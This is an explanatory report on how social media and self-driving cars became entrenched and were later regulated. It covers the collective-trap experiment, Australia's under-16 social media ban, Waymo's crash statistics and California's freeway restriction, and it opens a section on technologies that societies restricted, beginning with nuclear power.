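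## How did social media become entrenched, and why did regulation return?

Social media platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok mainly carry what their users post and use algorithms to choose what each person sees. Like high-frequency trading, social media was already entrenched by the time it caused widespread alarm. But far more people used social media, and most of them welcomed it for about a decade.

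### Section 230 and the early welcome

In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory message. Prodigy removed some offensive posts, and the court thought this made it a publisher, like a newspaper. An earlier court had ruled that CompuServe, a rival that did not review posts, was not liable. Companies were therefore safer if they ignored their users' posts.

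Members of Congress Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The law does not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of what somebody else posts, and a service can remove material in good faith without losing that protection. If a user posts a false accusation on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook. An appeals court held in 1997 that the protection applies even when the company knows about the post and leaves it up. The main exceptions are for federal crimes and intellectual property.

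Section 230 removed a cost that would have grown with every new user, though it did not make people want to use Facebook. No company could check billions of posts the way a newspaper checks its letters page. Congress did set one limit for children in 1998, when it required websites to get parents' consent before collecting personal data from anyone under 13. Most platforms responded by setting a minimum age of 13 but seldom checked users' ages.

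*Time* named "You", meaning people who posted online, its Person of the Year in 2006, and many commentators credited Facebook and Twitter with helping the Arab uprisings of 2011. Each person who joined gave their friends more reason to join, a case of increasing returns. Shops, newspapers and political campaigns moved to the platforms to reach their customers, readers and voters. By the end of 2016, 1.86 billion people used Facebook at least once a month.

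### Scandals and failed bills

Opinion turned against social media after the 2016 US presidential election. Facebook estimated that posts by a Russian propaganda organization might have reached 126 million Americans. In 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, and United Nations investigators said that Facebook had helped spread hatred of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked the company's internal research on Instagram, which it owned. One slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues.

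In polls by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71 per cent in 2015 to 50 per cent in 2019. By 2021, 56 per cent wanted more regulation of the largest technology companies. But Facebook's monthly users rose to 2.9 billion by the end of that year, despite a campaign urging people to delete their accounts.

Congress did little. A 2017 bill that would have required online political advertisers to say who paid for their ads never got a vote. A general privacy bill cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in 2022 but went no further. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The main change to Section 230 was a 2018 law that removed its protection in some cases involving sex trafficking.

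Members of both parties kept proposing reforms, so resignation explains little of this failure. They disagreed about what was wrong. Many Democrats thought the platforms removed too few harmful posts, while many Republicans thought they removed too many conservative ones, so a majority favored changing Section 230 but no particular change had majority support. The companies also lobbied heavily. The years of failure were mainly American, since the European Union passed a strict privacy law that took effect in 2018 and a law on platforms' handling of illegal content in 2022.

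### Did the platforms seem inevitable first?

Social media partly reverses the sequence in this report's title, because the platforms were hard to remove before many people thought they were unsustainable. It is harder to establish whether they also seemed inevitable. Before 2016 few people had reason to ask whether Facebook could be stopped, and pollsters do not seem to have asked them. The best early evidence is the 2015 survey on digital resignation, in which most American internet users felt they had lost control of their personal data. That survey came before the scandals, but it was about marketers in general, not social media in particular.

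After 2016, people seem to have increasingly believed both that the platforms did serious harm and that they had to be on them. Many users may simply have decided that the benefits outweighed the harm, but an experiment with American college students suggests another explanation.

### The collective-trap experiment

A collective trap is a product that people use because others use it, even though many would prefer that nobody used it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether TikTok and Instagram fit this description. In the summer of 2023, the economists asked more than 1,000 students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks.

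The students had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers told them that a computer would pick a random sum and offer it only to those whose answers implied they would accept it. A student who would really quit for $30 but claimed to need $80 might miss a welcome offer of $50. One who claimed to need only $10 might have to quit for $15.

Each student valued three situations. In the first, the student quit while everybody else stayed. In the second, the researchers were also paying the other participants on campus to quit, so some of the student's friends would probably be gone. In the third, all the participants on campus, including the student, would lose their accounts together. The researchers promised to carry out this mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at the university.

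| What happens for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| The user quits alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The user quits while others are being paid to quit | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants on campus quit, including the user | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first row is what economists normally measure, and it makes TikTok look valuable. The last row shows that the average user would pay to be rid of it if the others lost it too.

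The two figures also put a dollar value on being left out. Suppose a campus without TikTok is worth zero to a student. Being on TikTok with everyone else is then worth −$24, since the student would pay $24 to have it gone from campus. Quitting alone is $55 worse, or −$79. The student therefore stays on TikTok, because one person can only choose between losing $24 and losing $79. Students who did not use TikTok were even keener to see it gone, and 83 per cent would have paid something for that.

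Users disagreed more than the averages show. Sixty per cent of TikTok users would have paid for the mass deactivation, but only 46 per cent of Instagram users would have. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same researchers, the most common reason users gave for staying on an app they wished did not exist was the fear of missing out. Among these users, 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok gave it as their main reason.

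Students might also have been expressing a general dislike of phones or technology companies. To check, the researchers ran the same experiment on navigation apps, where missing out on what friends are doing hardly matters. Students still wanted money to give those up, even if everyone else lost them too. This makes a general dislike unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that some students wanted TikTok gone for other people's good, rather than because they were trapped by it themselves.

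The sample is a more serious problem. Only 57 per cent of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46 per cent of those who began the Instagram one, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. People who love an app are probably less willing to join a study that might take it away, so the true average valuation could be less negative. When students were asked whether they would prefer a world without the app, 33 per cent of TikTok users said yes, compared with the 60 per cent who would have paid for a mass deactivation. Doubt that the deactivation would happen may have had the opposite effect, making the average look less negative than it is. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of a mass deactivation at only about 45 per cent, and those who thought it more likely valued it more.

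*Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) reports choice experiments with 19,923 American users, in which a month's access was worth $78 on average for X and $101 for Facebook. These values may be compatible with the trap. Like the first row of the table, they measure what one person loses by leaving while everybody else stays, so part of the value may come from avoiding being left out. The paper also found that users' own connections accounted for only 8 to 24 per cent of a platform's value. This is harder to reconcile with the trap, because it suggests that people stay for much besides their friends.

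If users left an app together, they might move to another one. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) compared a ban on TikTok for all Americans with one person deactivating their account, and found that people valued other social apps much more under the ban. Closing one platform could therefore make the others more attractive.

### What happens to people who leave?

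People can be trapped into using an app they wish didn't exist, even if it doesn't damage their health. Whether social media harms health, especially teenagers', is a separate dispute with a large literature.

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media harm teenagers. Depression and anxiety among teenagers, particularly girls, rose in several countries from the early 2010s, just as phones and social media came to fill their free time. Haidt thinks the timing, the experiments and teenagers' own accounts together suggest that one caused the other. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing the book in *Nature*, replied that researchers had looked for large effects but mostly found small or mixed ones, and that unhappiness may lead teenagers to use social media more. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded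 that the research did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population.

Much of the dispute concerns correlations, which are weak evidence about causes. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge objected that the analysis combined television with social media and boys with girls, and that the link was several times stronger for girls' use of social media alone.

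Experiments can provide better evidence. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in the weeks before the 2020 US election. The researchers randomly assigned 27 per cent to receive $150 for staying off the platform for six weeks. The rest received $25 for staying off for one week, so both groups experienced quitting. Afterward, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious during the previous four weeks.

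People who left Facebook for the longer period scored 0.060 standard deviations better on emotional state, enough to move the median person to about the 52nd percentile. The gain from leaving Instagram was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested. For comparison, an average psychological treatment improves emotional state by 0.27, and young people's emotional state, measured on a different index, worsened by 0.37 between 2008 and 2022. The Instagram gain came mainly from women under 25, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, so the result is only suggestive.

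Both camps can use these results. The gains are small, and smaller than Haidt's argument might suggest. But every participant was an adult, and people who quit Instagram spent the time they saved on other apps. Participants also quit individually. If the trap experiment is right, someone who quits alone escapes the app's bad effects but misses out on what others are doing there, so the measured gain could be smaller than the gain from everyone leaving. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) studied the opposite change, Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, when whole campuses joined at about the same time. They found that students' mental health got worse, though Facebook then had no news feed and was a very different product.

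Governments have decided to regulate social media even though no experiment has taken it away from whole schools or towns of children for long enough to settle whether it harms them.

### Australia's first year

Australia's parliament voted in November 2024 to bar children under 16 from holding social media accounts, and the ban began on 10 December 2025. ABC News' *The UK is banning children's social media use* (2026) reports that it applies to ten platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. Companies that don't take reasonable steps to remove under-age accounts can be fined up to A$49.5 million (about US$35 million), but children and parents face no penalty.

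By June 2026, the government said companies had closed almost five million accounts. That is more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15, so the total must include many spare or forgotten accounts. According to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026), Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it had removed 1,536,000 accounts in the first year.

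Survey results from children are less impressive. In July, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, published *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first report of a two-year evaluation. It compares answers from just before the ban with answers from the following March and April. Internet Retailing reports that the findings come from 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents. The share of children with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). But the share using a platform, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent.

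The share of children using a platform without their own account rose from about 34 to 39 per cent, assuming every account holder also used a platform. Some of this use is legal, because Australia's under-16 ban covers accounts, not watching videos while logged out. FBC News' *Most Australian teens still on social media three months after under-16 ban* (2026) reports that most children used social media as often as before and that their parents knew less about it. Some children may be worse off if losing their accounts also means losing parental controls.

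Only 7 per cent of children told eSafety that they had got round the restrictions with a VPN, software that hides a user's location. Most children who had accounts before the ban had kept them or opened new ones, which eSafety blamed on the companies' weak age checks. There was also no clear sign that children had moved elsewhere online. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reported no statistically significant change in their use of AI chatbots.

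These figures show that the ban started weakly, but they don't show how it affected children's sleep or mood, because they cover only a few months and Australia has no unaffected group of children for comparison. Later evidence on compliance is no more encouraging. *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a study in which 85 per cent of children aged 12 to 15 were still using social media.

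The trap experiment suggests why weak early enforcement matters. With four in five of their peers still on social media, children who obeyed were in much the same position as a student who quits alone. If better enforcement removed most of a child's friends, staying would be worth less and more children might leave willingly. In the experiment, even the prospect of some friends leaving cut the value of TikTok from $55 to $39.

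Better enforcement depends partly on the size of the fines. Meta took in about US$200 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine equals less than two hours of its revenue. No company had paid a fine by June, although eSafety had been investigating five platforms since March. The government has announced plans to double the maximum fine.

### Bans or design rules

Other governments did not wait for Australia's results. In July 2026, the news agency AFP counted more than 20 countries with restrictions proposed or in force, including five where they had already taken effect, in a tally printed in Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*. Britain announced in June that it would bar under-16s from platforms including Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and aims to start by early 2027. *Countries move to ban social media for children* (Ayobami, 2026) reports that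 in September the European Commission proposed banning social media for children under 13 and allowing only limited, supervised access until 15.

Many of these laws restrict social media without imposing an Australian-style ban. Brazil requires under-16s' accounts to be linked to a parent's and forbids addictive features such as endless scrolling and autoplaying videos. Canada's bill would create a regulator that could ban under-16s from a platform unless the company showed that it could remove certain harmful content. California passed a law in September against offering addictive features to under-16s.

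Perrino (2026), in *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, concluded from such cases that most governments prefer rules on how platforms work over outright bans. Perrino counted more than 60 countries formally exploring restrictions, but only seven with a ban in effect. Estonia, Mexico and South Africa had rejected or opposed a full ban. Malaysia, which AFP had counted among the countries with rules in force, quietly postponed its ban to January 2027 after companies declined to carry out the identity checks.

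The count supports only the narrower conclusion that few countries have managed to bring in a full ban so far. Some of the 60 may still choose one, and the European proposal combines a ban for younger children with other rules. Perrino also works with colleagues at the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, and may be quicker than others to see the drawbacks of age checks.

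The two kinds of rule address different harms. A limit on endless scrolling helps people who stay online longer than they mean to, but does little for someone who stays because all their friends are there. Bursztyn and colleagues think their results most strongly support rules against features that make life worse for people who stay off a platform. An age limit goes further only if companies enforce it, since it tries to remove the whole group of friends at once.

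### The verdicts in American courts

In the United States, Section 230 protects companies from liability for what users post, so lawyers sued over design features that the companies had built themselves, such as endless scrolling and notifications. A California judge let claims of this kind go to trial.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood and blamed them for her depression and anxiety. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for most of the harm. TikTok and Snapchat's owner had settled before the trial. A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. Meta and YouTube said they would appeal.

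The sums are small for companies of this size, but thousands of similar claims were pending. A jury's decision that an app harmed one woman is not evidence about the average teenager, so researchers who doubt the average effect can still accept the verdict. The verdicts matter more for the law, because if higher courts uphold them, platforms could face large costs for their design even if Congress doesn't change Section 230.

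### Why only children?

The students in the trap experiment and the people who deactivated Facebook and Instagram were all adults, but the laws that followed apply almost entirely to children, partly for legal reasons. In 2017 the US Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, because it restricted too much lawful speech. A US ban covering all adults would therefore have little chance of surviving in court.

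Adults also have more to lose, including customers, professional contacts and an audience, and they can vote against whoever takes these away. Most democracies let adults choose their own bad habits. The trap weakens that principle, because no student acting alone could choose the campus that the average student preferred. But the trap alone doesn't justify a ban, which would have overridden the 54 per cent of Instagram users in the experiment who would not have paid to remove the platform.

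Governments could model restrictions for children on existing age limits. Australia's government compared its social media ban to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The platforms had also accepted the principle of an age limit when they set their own at 13, so governments had to argue only about what the age should be and how to check it. Parents, a large group, had a reason to want a law, because forbidding social media on their own may isolate their child, whereas a law also applies to the child's classmates.

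The new rules also affect adults, because a platform has to estimate every user's age to find those under 16. Some people will have to show identification or a photograph of their face. Reddit has challenged the ban in Australia's highest court, where a government lawyer defended it in November 2026 as a modest and justified curb on political expression.

Children's access is also less entrenched than adults' because new children keep reaching the age at which they would have joined. A fifteen-year-old in December 2025 stood to lose years of messages and photographs, while a child who was eight then has no account to give up and will turn 16 in about 2033. If most of that child's classmates also stay off, the age limit will have prevented entrenchment among them instead of having to undo it. eSafety's two-year evaluation will end too early to show whether this happens.

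## Have self-driving cars become normal?

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary sight in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Yet in early 2025 about six in ten American drivers told the motoring association AAA that they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Opinion has changed direction more than once. In the mid-2010s companies said self-driving cars were certain to arrive soon, but many investors gave up on them a few years later, before the cars had spread.

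### Early forecasts and the death of Elaine Herzberg

In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised to put cars without steering wheels into taxi service by 2021. The same year John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025.

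In a 2017 Pew survey, about two-thirds of Americans expected most vehicles on the road to be driverless within 50 years, although 56 per cent said they would not want to ride in one. Self-driving cars therefore seemed inevitable to many people before anyone could buy a ride.

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classed her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and restarted its prediction of her path with each change. Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, which people have kept doing since Los Angeles outlawed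 it in 1925, so the software never classed her as a pedestrian.

Arizona's governor barred Uber from testing in the state, and Uber kept its self-driving cars off all public roads for nine months, but other companies kept testing. In October 2018, Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, received California's first permit to test with nobody at the wheel. *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* (Coren, 2018) reports that sixty other companies already had permission to test there with safety drivers.

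### Investors retreat and Cruise loses its permits

Uber handed its self-driving unit to a startup, Aurora, in 2020, and Lyft sold its own to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Nobody had banned driverless cars, but these companies doubted that the cars would earn a profit soon enough. For a few years, self-driving cars seemed unsustainable mainly because of their cost.

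Waymo and General Motors' Cruise kept going in San Francisco. In August 2023 a state commission let both charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour, although the fire department had complained that the cars blocked its engines. Protesters had been disabling the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman crossing a downtown street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. It judged the cars unsafe and said that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging, which Cruise disputed. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on them.

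### Waymo's safety record

Waymo grew while its rivals left. It gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) puts the weekly figure at more than half a million. In September 2026, Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). But it still drives only about four million miles a week, roughly one mile for every 15,000 that Americans drive.

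By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and it publishes a comparison of its crashes over that distance with a human benchmark.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 per cent fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 per cent fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 per cent fewer |

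Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes that injured someone, compared with just over 1,000 predicted by the benchmark. The 180 include crashes that other drivers caused.

Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police reports and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car crashed after 100. A Waymo car that crashes after 100 miles has done no worse than either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if the benchmark counted crashes.

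Waymo adjusts the human benchmark in two ways. It gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human injury crash rate, because federal researchers estimate that people never report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to police, whereas Waymo must report all of its own. Without the second adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo would still have 74 per cent fewer injury crashes.

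Waymo chose the methods and its employees wrote the main studies, but journals have reviewed the methods, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The insurer Swiss Re also worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, which do not depend on police reports. In 25 million miles of driving, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent car models. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who had no part in Waymo's research, read the reports of its most serious crashes and concluded that other drivers had caused most of them.

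Other criticisms are harder to answer. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it shows that Waymo does better than the current mix of drivers, but not necessarily better than a sober, attentive one. Waymo says nobody has good figures on how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, although human crash rates rise late at night.

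It is also still uncertain how often self-driving cars kill people compared with human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it kills no more often than human drivers do. Waymo has driven nearly that far, but its cars have been in at least two fatal crashes, in both of which somebody else ran into a Waymo. This record suggests that Waymo's cars cause few deaths, but it doesn't settle whether they kill more often than human drivers do. Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate result for deaths.

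### Why California closed the freeways

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in California in November 2025. In May 2026, several of its cars drove into freeway construction zones, and it paused freeway rides nationwide. In June, it recalled thousands of cars because some had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. A recall of cars like these usually means a software update. Freeway rides began gradually returning in late July.

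The fix failed in early November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating without drivers on any freeway in the state. The DMV's spokesman, quoted in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, called the cars' repeated entry into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety."

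Within a week Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On 19 November it filed two more recalls. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo had already updated how its cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand, but was still working on a fix for closed lanes. The company continues to test on freeways with a specialist in the car.

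The ban is consistent with the 82 per cent figure because the benchmark leaves out freeways and nobody was hurt in the closed lanes. An injury rate also does not count dangerous behaviour that has not caused an injury, such as speeding past a road crew without hitting anyone or blocking a fire engine.

Self-driving cars are also more likely than people to repeat one another's mistakes. One careless driver may enter a closed lane while the next driver sees the cones. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a fault that sends one into a closed lane is likely to send others there, as it apparently did on Route 101. A software update can correct the whole fleet, but if the update fails, every car still has the fault. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is now examining a similar failure. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with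 flashing red lights, but most of the known violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix.

The DMV responded differently from NASA, which placed a constraint on launches because of the shuttle's burnt seals and then waived it for each flight. The DMV let the cars back onto freeways after a repair, then imposed a stricter limit when the repair failed. The order will last until Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and similar conditions.

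### How a permit can restrict one kind of road

The DMV could close the freeways without stopping the service because California gives permission in stages. A company can get a permit to test with a safety driver, then to test without a driver, and then to deploy the cars to the public. The basic rule in the department's draft regulations is that no company may deploy an autonomous vehicle on a public road until the department has approved its application (California DMV, 2025). The state's Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether the company may carry paying passengers.

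Each DMV permit also specifies where and when the cars may drive. Waymo's 2018 testing permit covered city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits up to 65 miles per hour, by day and night, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). The department can therefore change one condition without changing the others. In November it added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026), while rides on city streets continued.

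A partial restriction makes it easier for a regulator to act early. If the DMV could only have shut down a service that gives hundreds of thousands of rides, it might have waited until a construction worker was hurt. The restriction also gives Waymo a clear reason to fix the fault. Cruise, by contrast, lost both of its driverless permits at once, after an injury and an accusation that it had hidden evidence.

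California strengthened its rules for driverless cars in 2026. Police can now cite the cars for moving violations, and companies must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits to them, and Sierra Daily News reports that a company whose cars ignore such an order may have its permit restricted or suspended.

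Cities have little say over whether self-driving cars come. After the state commission approved Waymo's expansion in August 2026, the San Diego public broadcaster KPBS headlined a report *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026). The headline describes San Diegans' legal position fairly well, though it is poor evidence of how they felt.

The federal government does not license self-driving cars before they reach the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. Most of the standards concern the vehicle rather than how it drives. NHTSA now plans to add tests of driving behavior and hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). It has also proposed to loosen its design rules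 by no longer requiring a brake pedal in cars that no human will ever drive.

### Opinion with and without the cars

AAA has asked American drivers about self-driving cars since 2016. The answers do not show a steady movement toward acceptance.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride in a self-driving car |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75 per cent |
| Early 2017 | 78 per cent |
| Late 2017 | 63 per cent |
| April 2018 | 73 per cent |
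| Early 2019 | 71 per cent |
| Early 2022 | 55 per cent |
| Early 2023 | 68 per cent |
| Early 2024 | 66 per cent |
| Early 2025 | 61 per cent |

Fear rose by ten points in the months around Herzberg's death, though a Tesla driver using the company's driver-assistance system also died in a widely reported crash five days after her. The larger rise, in 2023, came before the Cruise accident, so the accident cannot have caused it. Pew also found that the share of Americans who said they would want to ride in a driverless vehicle fell from 44 per cent in 2017 to 37 per cent in 2021. Few respondents in either survey could have ridden in one.

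Opinion in San Francisco moved the other way. GrowSF, a local political group friendly to the technology industry, found that support for driverless taxis among the city's voters rose from 44 per cent in September 2023 to 67 per cent in July 2025. The national and local figures are not directly comparable, because someone can be afraid to ride in a driverless car and still think the city should allow it. San Francisco's residents may also have been unusually open to new technology from the start, which would explain high support but not a 23-point rise in under two years.

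In places without self-driving cars, politicians have had less reason to defend them. New York governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City, but withdrew the plan the next month because it lacked support in the legislature.

But experience with the cars doesn't always raise support. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at intersections across San Francisco, and on 4 July 2026 stalled cars added to gridlock. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reported that some residents were souring on cars they had once embraced. In 2025, Mayor Daniel Lurie welcomed Waymo onto Market Street, which is closed to most private cars. In July 2026, he backed a bill by Congressman Kevin Mullin to set federal standards for how the cars behave around emergency workers. *Federal lawmaker steps in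 after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) makes clear that Lurie was asking for the cars to behave better, not for their removal.

### How safe is safe enough?

In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), the psychologists Azim Shariff and Jean-François Bonnefon and the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan report three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants. People wanted self-driving cars to be far safer than the average human driver before they would use them, mainly because they trusted a machine less than a person and most believed they drove better than average.

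The second reason can make a refusal seem sensible to the person refusing. Suppose a woman believes she crashes half as often as the average driver. A car that crashes 20 per cent less often than average would seem to her 60 per cent more dangerous than driving herself. A car with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than average, which is Waymo's figure, would have about a third of the rate she believes she has. In a Chinese survey by Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Waymo's injury rate is already between five and six times lower than its benchmark.

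Safety is probably not the only obstacle, or many more Americans would be willing to ride. Some have not heard the safety figures, and others may not trust numbers a company publishes about itself. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Nusca that people expect the technology to be "magnitudes safer" and to work perfectly. He thought companies would earn more trust by being open about its limits, including the remote staff who help the cars when they get stuck. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan had gone further, suggesting that advocates might be wrong to emphasize safety so much.

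*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), an earlier study by the same three researchers, suggests that a rule can make a technology safer overall but less attractive to buyers. Most participants approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, but they would rather buy a car that protected its passengers. They were also much less willing to buy a self-driving car if the law required it to make the sacrifice. However, such emergencies are rare, and hypothetical purchases are weak evidence of real ones.

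### Repair or habituation?

Waymo's measured safety has hardly changed as it has grown. A study published in 2024 found about 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, through October 2023. Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer at around 170 million miles, and its current figure is the same. The figures are only roughly comparable because Waymo's cities and methods have changed, but they show no large improvement while support in San Francisco was rising.

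Two other changes produced the improvement. Cruise, whose car had dragged a pedestrian, left San Francisco. In June 2024 Waymo dropped its waiting list there and let anyone book a ride. This made the service far more useful, which counts as repair even when the risk stays the same.

Familiarity probably explains much of the rest of the change. This looks like habituation, since the risk per mile had not fallen. But while people in Cincinnati got used to cars as the number of deaths climbed, San Franciscans were getting used to cars that had been safer than they feared, at least on city streets, so some of the change was learning. Separating learning from habituation would require asking the same people, before and after the cars arrived, how dangerous they thought the cars were, and no published survey seems to have done so.

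Entrenchment explains little of how normal self-driving cars seem. Riders could go back to taxis with human drivers tomorrow, and few jobs or buildings depend on Waymo. This is partly why a state agency could take the cars off the freeways with so little disruption. Such restrictions will get harder to impose smoothly if people give up their own cars or choose homes assuming a driverless ride will always be available.

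## When has a technology that seemed inevitable been restricted?

The examples of alarming technologies that come to mind are mostly ones that survived, because people seldom think about technologies that nobody uses. Cars, high-frequency trading, social media and self-driving cars are all still in use, so anyone judging from these four would conclude that alarm about a technology almost never stops it. This is selection bias, in which the way of choosing examples distorts the conclusion.

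Matthijs Maas, who studies law and AI governance, argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how often societies restrict technologies, because they remember new weapons and failed arms treaties while unbuilt technologies end up as footnotes. People may also assume afterward that an abandoned technology would never have worked, and so fail to count it as a case of restraint. Suppose 100 technologies caused alarm over a century, and societies abandoned or tightly limited 40 of them. Someone who remembered all 60 survivors but only four of the others would think that 94 per cent of alarming technologies survive, rather than 60 per cent.

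A fair sample of technologies that seemed inevitable would have to start from what people said at the time. A historian could list every new technology that a country's parliament debated as a danger between 1950 and 1980, note whether the speakers thought anyone could stop it, and check what had become of each one 30 years later. The historian would also need a rule for telling restraint from failure, because a company that drops an unprofitable machine has not restrained itself. Nobody seems to have done this. Existing collections of cases are biased toward restraint because their compilers went looking for it. Individual cases can therefore show that restriction is possible and how it worked, but not how often it happens.

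### Nuclear power

American officials once expected the country to have many hundreds of nuclear reactors, and they felt they were in a race. In 1953 Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), warned of a "nuclear power race" that the Soviet Union might win, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (Gielecki and Hewlett, 1994) reports that in 1972 the AEC forecast between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of US nuclear capacity by 2000. A large reactor provides about one gigawatt. At the end of 2000 the country had 97.9 gigawatts, less than an eighth of the lowest forecast.

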